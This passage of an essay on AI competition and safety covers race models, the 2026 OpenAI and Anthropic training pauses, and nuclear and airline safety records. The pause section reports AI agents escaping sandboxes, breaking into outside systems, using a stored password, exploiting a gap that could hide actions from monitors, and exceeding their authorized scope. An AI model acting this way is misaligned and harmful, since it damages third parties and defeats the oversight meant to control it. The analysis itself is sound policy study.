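Polborn disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues because the two models treat the losers differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, only the winner's AI is switched on, so a team that takes an extra risk faces the added danger only if it wins. In Polborn's, every developer brings a product to market, and the most reckless product determines whether there is a catastrophe. A developer that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's therefore always faces the added danger, however many competitors it has. But its gain shrinks as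 the number of developers grows, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins. The gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This equals 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five.

Polborn's assumption seems closer to the truth for current AI companies, since ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all in use at once. But the original assumption may fit better if the first system to improve itself leaves the others behind. Polborn's result also depends on how much developers care about winning. In his model, having two developers is worst only if they care less about winning than about avoiding the catastrophe. If they care more, having three can be worse.

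Polborn reached a different result a year later in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which divides a fixed pool of resources among firms and lets each firm split its share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical number, firms race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three co-authors work, explains that a firm that dropped out would still suffer the catastrophe if another firm caused it, so it may as well stay and hope to win.

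This paper supports a partial merger in some circumstances, and it also gives a reason to fund the merged project well. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can lower the chance of catastrophe, because each then has enough for both safety and speed, but when there are many, extra resources make the race more dangerous.

### Slowing down without a merger

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two selfish firms could hold back without being forced to. Each firm can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, and can see the other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm moves ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits.

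If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, they go no faster than their safety work allows, and in between either outcome can last. In the cautious outcome, a leader can pause because the firm behind will have the same reason to stop once it catches up. So fear of a shared disaster can restrain the firms without a merger, provided the danger is great enough and the firms believe in it. Firms that think the danger is small will keep racing, whatever outsiders think.

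Secrecy makes this harder. If a firm can develop an AI model internally for months before its rival notices, it can build a lead that the rival cannot respond to in time. Knowledge was harmful in the original model, but there the teams move once and cannot respond to what they learn. Companies that release a new AI model every few months are more like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game, which is an argument for inspection as an alternative to merging.

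Other authors disagree about how much fear of catastrophe can slow a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the catastrophe strikes both sides whoever causes it, so waiting doesn't protect a country from its rival's mistakes. The size of the catastrophe then doesn't affect when countries choose to deploy, and making people more afraid of it would not slow the race.

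Competition can also make companies too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare competing firms with firms that maximize their joint profit, as a merged company would. Competitors sometimes release too early because they want to be first. At other times each holds back, hoping to learn from another's experiment, when a merged company would have gone ahead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how coordination would change the speed and risk of an AI race. It models the period between AI that automates software engineering for machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power each lab may spend on making its models more capable, they take 69 months,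 and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the comparison between the two cases is a result.

In Gan's model, unlike in the original, delay also adds risk because a slower lab spends more months with each dangerous system. Delay therefore helps only if safety research is productive enough to make up for the longer exposure.

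Gan separates two reasons for racing, both of which a full merger would remove. Labs compete for a commercial prize, and each lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Removing the competition for the prize first closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 69 percent of the gap if that chance is 25 percent. The competition accounts for a smaller share if it is removed second.

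Labs would also lose the incentive to race, without merging, if they all published their discoveries immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, because that research would advance everyone. In the model, the labs then slow to the coordinated pace. Gan accepts that real labs publish late and keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals can read what they do publish.

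He is less hopeful about restraint by a single lab. If one of the three adopts the coordinated pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule binding all three. He applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each lab in the model still gains as much from going faster as it would without the accord.

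## The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic: caution under competition

In most of these models, developers with close rivals neglect safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had close rivals throughout 2026, yet both halted or delayed some of their work for safety reasons. Their pauses let us check how cautious a company can be while competing and what it gives up by being cautious.

### Promises that depended on rivals

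In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the full-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

That same month, Anthropic began holding back a new model, Mythos. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay critical of the company, Anthropic held it back until June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. So Anthropic was still willing to be cautious when it had a lead it could give up.

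Scientific American reported that in June Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely based on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. Tech Trenches objects that a company never has to keep a promise that depends on every rival doing the same, because at least one rival will refuse.

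In July, employees of the American frontier companies published an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 people had signed it by the time Fist and Khan described it in *Should we pace AI self improvement*. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages in support. The signatories' appeal to the government suggests that many of them doubted their employers could slow down much alone.

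### OpenAI stops twice

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. The two-week pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

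The second halt followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that should have had no internet access found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's report that it stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The company abandoned the model involved and promised to check the repair and test its defenses by attacking them before resuming. Work on weaker models could continue.

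Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say how long the pause would last or which other models it affected. Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organization Nightingale, told the magazine that the big question was whether OpenAI would patch the problem and restart as fast as possible or find the root cause.

OpenAI restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on the day of the escape, but OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, so much of its frontier work may have stopped for only about a week. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set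 up its own services, which the company repaired in addition to closing the original gap.

Outsiders could confirm little of this. OpenAI waited until 23 October to announce that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

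On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Shelving it may have hurt OpenAI more than either halt.

### Anthropic delays a model nobody has seen

Anthropic's first halt also followed failures. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes cybersecurity tests in which a setup error left the test environment connected to the internet. Four models got into real computer systems, and one used a stored password to take control of an outside organization's system. Anthropic then suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning.

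Anthropic's next delay had no such trigger. In its IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company said it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. On 30 November Amodei said the delay would run from November to January and that the company was also using the time to improve alignment. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

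Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and stopped general release of new ones. But it had kept launching products through the autumn. Tech Trenches lists the launches of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR had evaluators inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Evaluators in that position could check a schedule, but the public would learn the result only if the company let them publish it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative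 in its November report.

On 30 November Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Olle Häggström, who wants developers to stop altogether, had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After the announcement, Häggström (2026) revised that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

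### What caution cost

Rivals carried on during the pauses. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI stopped its training run, although it had presumably planned the launch well before then. Google seems to have kept going during Anthropic's delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

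OpenAI said on 30 November that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. It was also arguing that all developers should follow the same standards, so it had a reason to stress how much it had lost by acting alone. We can't check the claim against a share price because OpenAI is still private.

Revenue gives a little evidence the other way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judges in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, when OpenAI halted work twice. He puts Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, which he considers slow growth for Anthropic. His explanations include unpopular Claude models and the strength of Astra, and he doesn't mention pauses. The pretraining delay couldn't have affected these sales, since Anthropic had not planned to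 start training that model until November.

Anthropic's share price is even less informative. The company sold its shares at $83 each, and on 19 November they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. On 24 November they fell as low as $79.42, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* links the fall to high valuations, expensive data centers and a wider sell-off in technology shares. On 30 November, when Amodei described the delay, the price rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85.

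Investors were hardly reacting to news of the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed it in the prospectus five weeks earlier. Tech Trenches adds that funds tracking MSCI's global indexes had to buy the shares that day. The sale itself is better evidence, because investors knew about the delay and still offered more than $500 billion for shares. A month or two of caution clearly did not deter them.

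A longer pause might set Anthropic back. The company warned in its prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Mowshowitz also reads the document to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of the work of building AI, which is the process Amodei wants to slow down. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

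### Cautious, but only for weeks

Both companies were careful despite having rivals close behind. Between them they gave up a trained model, a planned release and a large part of a technical lead. Anthropic delayed its pretraining even though no incident had forced it to. These decisions are evidence against the claim that a company with competitors can't accept any of the alignment tax.

The pauses are still consistent with a more modest claim, that competition limits how long a company will delay its work for safety. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it. A company that needed a year to solve an alignment problem would fall far behind, and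 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has faced that choice. Each chose a task it could expect to finish in weeks, such as closing a gap in a network or protecting weights from thieves.

These tasks also protected the companies themselves. If Anthropic's weights were stolen, a competitor would get its most valuable property, and another break-in by OpenAI's agents could lead to lawsuits or new laws. Companies have weaker commercial reasons to act when most of the harm would fall on other people, or when the danger would appear only in a much stronger model. Racing is most worrying in those cases, and the pauses provide little evidence about them.

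Three of the halts followed a failure the company could see. If the first serious failure is irreversible, stopping afterwards would be too late. A merged project might also wait for failures, because removing rivals does not by itself make managers notice danger earlier.

### Does competition spread good practice?

Recruits are only one part of Amodei's "Race to the Top". He also mentions safety techniques that rivals can copy once a company publishes them, and risk reports that help the public judge the whole industry. He thinks a company influences others most when it is in the lead, but he admits that staying there speeds up the field.

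The best example from 2026 is the embedded evaluator, an outside inspector with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to having them in September without waiting for rivals, and OpenAI followed, so one company's promise changed what a competitor was willing to do, without a merger or a law.

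In his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says the evaluators have not received full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Competition spread the practice and then weakened it, because companies keep from inspectors the secrets that rivals would want. A merged project would have less to hide from its own members, although its governments might be just as secretive toward outsiders.

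Mowshowitz replies more broadly that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and so pushes its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best current practice is far from adequate, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place. He also suspects that some applicants praise whichever practice they think Anthropic wants praised, which could mislead the companies they turn down.

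The race to the top also works best for practices that are easy to adopt or attractive. A company can admit inspectors and still release its next model on time. If it waited a year to release the model, few recruits or customers would reward it enough to make up for the delay. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law as well, and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

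### Rules that bind every developer

Common rules are the main alternative to a merger. The companies would stay separate, but all would have to take the same precautions. A company that spends two months testing a model loses less to its rivals if they must do so too.

Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, because it would give people time to study each model before it speeds up development of the next. Anthropic will wait only 14 days on its own. The difference between 14 days and 60 is a rough measure of how much caution the company thinks it gives up because of competition, unless it is asking Congress for more than it expects to get.

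*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a company finishes one model in January and a slightly better one in March, the January model continues to help with research during the March model's waiting period, so the company loses only the extra help the better model would have given. Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but in the AI Futures model his rule would not provide that much time.

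OpenAI would instead tie the rules to capability thresholds. In its statement of 30 November, it argues that companies need shared standards so that caution does not put them at a disadvantage. It complains that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A lower number means better predictions, and OpenAI regards it as the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models. The company has started publishing its own figures so that others can compare theirs. It wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, because later training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text.

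This rule could cause a much longer delay than Amodei's, because it has no fixed end. The first threshold would depend on monitoring, so nobody could build stronger models until someone found a way to monitor them. OpenAI has not said where the thresholds would be or who would enforce them. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman calls the limits "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

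The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not limit speed. Amodei says it encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. Inspectors would make a speed limit easier to enforce, because outsiders can see a public release much more easily than a company's internal use of a model. Without a limit, inspectors can mainly report what companies choose to do.

Rules like these could remove companies' fear that a rival will skip a precaution and get ahead. They could also define how much caution is enough, so that managers don't have to choose between safety and market share each time. But the rules would not remove the reward for winning. Under a 60-day wait, every company would still want to finish its model first so that its wait ended first. Companies would therefore compete harder in whatever the rule did not cover, perhaps by buying more chips or by describing capabilities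 research as safety work. Investors would still want a return on the data centers, and a national law would not bind Chinese developers.

A merger could also remove the commercial reward for getting ahead, at least among its members. But one management would then decide what is safe, and companies could no longer push one another toward better practice. Under common rules, a company could still do more than the law required and use that to recruit people.

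Some critics think the rules would benefit the largest companies most. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that rules aimed at laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. The first objection applies more strongly to a joint project, because its owners would both write the rules and build the systems.

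The companies probably can't agree on a slowdown by themselves. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. But in September President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's speed limit had no bill text or sponsor when he proposed it. A draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional staff, which leaked in October, was much narrower. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

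## Nuclear power and airlines: does less competition mean more safety?

Supporters of a merger expect developers with fewer rivals to be safer, while Amodei thinks rivals can also push each other toward better practice. The frontier AI industry's record is too short to settle the question. Nuclear power and aviation have decades of accident records, and the amount of competition in both has changed over time.

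A company's safety can depend on how many rivals it has, how much financial slack it has (money it can spend without endangering the business), and whether outsiders inspect its work. Their effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a town's two bakeries merge and the kitchen becomes cleaner. The staff may be less rushed without a rival, but the merged bakery may also have more money for cleaning, or the health inspector may have started visiting more often. Merging AI developers would change the number of rivals, but not necessarily their financial slack or whether outsiders inspect their work.

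### Reactors before and after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, in what is still the most serious accident at a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Most American utilities then had a local monopoly on selling electricity, and state regulators set their prices to cover their costs, so a utility could stop a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a rival. Yet Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book that draws on more than a hundred interviews, describes the industry's safety practices before the accident as appalling, which suggests that the lack of competition had not made these companies careful.

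Federal inspection had not made up for this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Companies applying for a license had to analyze only accidents in which a single thing failed, but at Three Mile Island two systems failed independently.

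The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Its main tool is the peer review, in which a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities visits each plant roughly every two years. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work, compares them with the best plants, and tells the managers in confidence what to fix. INPO can't close a plant, so it relies on peer pressure. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that the companies' chief executives attend a closed session every year where they see performers ranked from best to worst.

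Nuclear plant owners care about one another's performance because an accident at one plant hurts them all. Voters who want reactors closed after an accident may not care which company ran the one that failed, and the NRC may order changes at every similar plant. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all the other reactors must also contribute if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the total cover that owners needed at about $660 million. Insurers adjusted each plant's premiums to its safety record, so an owner could lose money through its own carelessness as well as someone else's.

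Utilities also had little to lose by cooperating, because those in different regions did not compete for the same customers. An operator in Georgia could tell one in Ohio how it had stopped a valve from sticking without losing customers.

Rees presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation, but the NRC also made reforms in the same years. It pressed utilities to redesign control rooms and train operators better, and its inspectors visited plants more often. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits these federal reforms with helping to make nuclear power relatively safe. Both sets of changes reached all American plants at about the same time, so nobody can compare plants that had only INPO with plants that had only a stricter regulator. Some critics doubted that the regulator had become much stricter. The Project on Government Oversight, a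 watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that certain "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) tries to measure the effect of scrutiny by comparing American reactors by how long regulators took to review their operating license applications. After many statistical controls, reactors whose reviews took 10 percent longer had about 4 percent fewer reportable safety events once they were running. Some of the delay came from state governments that took part in licensing, and a one-standard-deviation increase in their participation was associated with a 9 percent longer wait. These are correlations, so reactors with long reviews may have differed in ways the controls missed.

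France is a test of inspection without competition, because one company, EDF, runs all of the country's reactors. Bizet (2017) used differences in how closely local bodies monitored each plant, and found that closer monitoring made managers follow the rules for reporting incidents more faithfully but had no measurable effect on how much care they took over safety. In a study that counts reported events, fuller reporting can therefore look like worse safety. If American plants also report more fully when outsiders watch them, *Uranium Triangle* probably understates the benefit of scrutiny.

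### When utilities sold their reactors

Starting in the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold almost half of the 103 US reactors to independent companies, which sell power at market prices. A few large companies bought many of them, and the three largest owners came to control a third of US nuclear capacity. The industry had fewer owners, but they had more to gain from every extra hour a reactor ran.

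Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, examined four decades of records from individual reactors. They found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time shut down. In a 2011 working paper, they valued the gain at about $2.5 billion a year. Deregulation and consolidation happened together, so we can't tell from the 10 percent figure whether owners did better because they faced market prices or because a company with many reactors learns faster than a company with one. American markets can't be the whole explanation either, because reactors have become more reliable around the world since the 1970s, as Benson (2019) points out in *Unbundling the Atom*, although American plants are well ahead of those in other rich countries.

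More output could have meant less caution, because an owner can keep a reactor running by putting off maintenance. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the plants that utilities sold with the plants they kept, before and after the sales. Suppose the number of fires fell from 10 to 6 at the sold plants and from 10 to 8 at the others. This method would attribute only 2 of the 4 fewer fires to the sales, because fires also fell by 2 at the plants that weren't sold. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

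Hausman tracked fires, unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, the NRC's more serious enforcement actions, and workers' radiation exposure. All four fell at the sold plants relative to other plants, but each estimate is imprecise because such events are rare.

Hausman (2014) suggests a reason in a summary for the London School of Economics. A reactor costs little to run once built, so an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of profit each day it is shut, and a safety failure can shut it for a long time. Utilities with regulated prices had less to lose because those prices were meant to cover their costs anyway.

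She adds that this incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. An owner might skip repairs at a plant that is about to close, since the plant has few future profits to protect. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she has to assume that it rises and falls with smaller failures.

The sales may not have improved safety at all. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* re-examines the evidence on unplanned shutdowns. After it corrects several problems with the data and methods, the estimated effect of the sales is much smaller, and it is no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. Half of the sales had happened by 2001, so a benefit that depends on data from 2008 and 2009 is hard to attribute to them. Neither analysis found the harm that some policymakers had predicted, but these events are so rare that a modest harm could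 have gone undetected.

Hausman's explanation, if right, is a problem for a joint AI project. Governments might cover its costs whatever it produced, as regulated prices did for the old utilities. The project's managers would then be under less pressure to rush, but would also lose less from a failure.

### Airline profits and accidents

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled American air fares. According to the economist Nancy L. Rose, people worried about ending these controls because airlines that could not undercut each other's fares had competed on service instead, and safety may have benefited. Once fares could fall, an airline might save money in places that passengers do not see. Some critics believed this had happened, including the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, whom McKenzie quotes in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*. Dempsey wrote in 1990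 that intense price competition had harmed safety.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. She followed 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and compared each one's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales) the year before. She used the previous year's margin because a crash also reduces profits, so a margin from the same year could have made accidents look like the result of financial trouble. She used a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events. It gives every departure a small chance of an accident, which varies with the margin, average flight length, the airline's experience and a few other conditions, such as flying in Alaska.

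An increase of one standard deviation in the margin (7.6 percentage points) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the average rate for 1981 to 1986, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate is only borderline significant, but the effect became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. The pattern is therefore unlikely to arise only because well-managed airlines might both earn more and have fewer accidents.

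The effect is small compared with the general improvement in airline safety. In one version of Rose's model, the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year over the whole period, so an extra 7.6 points of profit margin had roughly the same effect as one year of that decline.

Profit seemed to matter most at the smaller airlines in the sample, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest. She also looked at incidents, such as near misses, between 1981 and 1986. A profit margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2 to 3 percent fewer at medium-sized ones, while the largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. The accident figures are more reliable, because airlines may differ in how honestly they report incidents. Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),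 which regulates safety, may watch the largest airlines more closely and leave them less freedom to cut safety spending in a bad year. If so, inspection can partly offset the effect of low profits on safety.

The end of fare controls is closer to a test of competition itself. Nine of the airlines in Rose's data began scheduled interstate service after 1978, and the older ones could cut fares to keep customers. Her model could have picked up a rise in accident risk after that year, but none appeared. However, the FAA oversaw airlines both before and after the change, and better aircraft could have hidden a modest increase in risk. Rose says her findings are not an argument for or against deregulation.

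Later research found a more complicated link with profit. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University (BYU), studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, an airline's chance of an accident was 7 percent lower for every 10 percent by which it missed or beat its profit goal. Airlines close to their goal were in the most danger, perhaps because a small saving was enough to reach it. Madsen doesn't think managers consciously trade safety for profit.

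Airlines seldom compete openly on safety. Savage argues that in theory some airlines should offer more safety than others, but that market failures lead mainstream airlines to offer similar levels. One likely failure is that passengers can't inspect an engine before they board. Amodei's race to the top has the same problem wherever customers and recruits can't see how careful a company is.

Competing airlines do cooperate on safety, however. In the late 1990s, the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together airlines, manufacturers, unions and government. Its members study accidents, choose the changes that would prevent the most deaths, and adopt them voluntarily. In a related program, airlines pool flight data and pilots' reports after removing the names. If five airlines each get one false ground-collision warning near the same airport, the pattern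 will show up only in the pooled data.

The team aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 percent in about ten years, and the FAA later reported a fall of 83 percent. The FAA also credits newer aircraft and regulations, so the team's share of the improvement is unknown. But its members included direct competitors, whereas INPO's utilities mostly did not compete with each other, and they did not need to merge to share what they had learned.

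### Two aircraft makers and the 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of the world's large passenger jets. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams usually take fewer risks than five, but in Polborn's first model, two is the most dangerous number of developers. Boeing was racing Airbus when it developed the 737 MAX, and the development went badly wrong.

Airbus had launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing answered by fitting larger engines to the 737, a design first certified in 1967. The engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. A faulty sensor set MCAS off repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots could not recover,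 and the two crashes killed 346 people.

A congressional inquiry followed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the A320neo. The company tried hard to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing the production line. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, Representative Rick Larsen, who led the aviation subcommittee, said senior managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms.

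Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have brought more FAA scrutiny, and it did not tell pilots that the software existed. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing kept the test result from the FAA and airlines, and no rule required the company to disclose it.

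The FAA's oversight failed too. The agency lets some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings, but did not pass them on to the FAA. In other cases, FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft internal survey, 49 percent of the FAA employees who responded believed that safety concerns would go unaddressed, and 43 percent thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

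A near miss the day before the first crash did not prevent it. MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft, but a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew how to cut the power to the part that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain reported some warnings in the maintenance log but not the remedy, so the next crew did not know the remedy.

The report, by the committee's Democratic staff, draws on about 600,000 pages of records and is much better evidence of what Boeing did than of why. Airbus was in the same race and did not produce an aircraft with this flaw. Boeing was also not short of customers. In November 2011 the Indonesian airline Lion Air ordered 230 of its jets, 201 of them the MAX, for $22 billion. Boeing feared losing future orders, and with only two manufacturers, almost any airline it lost would buy from Airbus. Boeing had already removed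 one rival by merging with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, but that did not end the race with Airbus.

### Rivals, slack and inspection

| Case | Rivals | Financial slack | Outside inspection | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors before 1979 | None locally | Prices covered costs | Weak | Partial meltdown |
| US reactors after the sales | Fewer owners, but market prices | High profits while running | Stronger, plus INPO | No clear harm |
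| US airlines after 1978 | New entrants and lower fares | Differed between airlines | FAA continued | No visible rise in accident risk |
| Boeing 737 MAX | One | Large orders, pressure on costs | Partly in Boeing's hands | Two crashes |

In these cases, the number of rivals predicts safety poorly. Local monopolies had appalling practices, and flying did not become measurably more dangerous when airlines gained rivals. The strength of inspection fits the safety record better, since the disasters happened where inspection was weak. But people tend to judge inspectors by whether an accident followed. If MCAS had never failed, fewer people would describe the FAA's oversight as poor. *Uranium Triangle* avoids this problem because it measures the scrutiny reactors received before they began to run.

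Financial slack is the most carefully measured factor, and its effect is fairly small. None of these studies varied the number of rivals while holding money and inspection constant, so we can't use them to estimate how much a merger alone would add to safety. But they are evidence against the assumption that a developer without rivals will be careful of its own accord.

### What carries over to AI

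Airlines and power companies do not compete for a decisive prize. An airline that falls behind a rival this year can recover next year. Some AI developers and governments think that whoever first builds a system that can improve itself could leave everyone else behind. If they are right, race pressure in AI is much stronger than anything in these records, so the harmless competition among airlines is weak evidence that competition in AI would be harmless too. The 737 MAX is a closer comparison, because Boeing feared losing years of orders to one rival.

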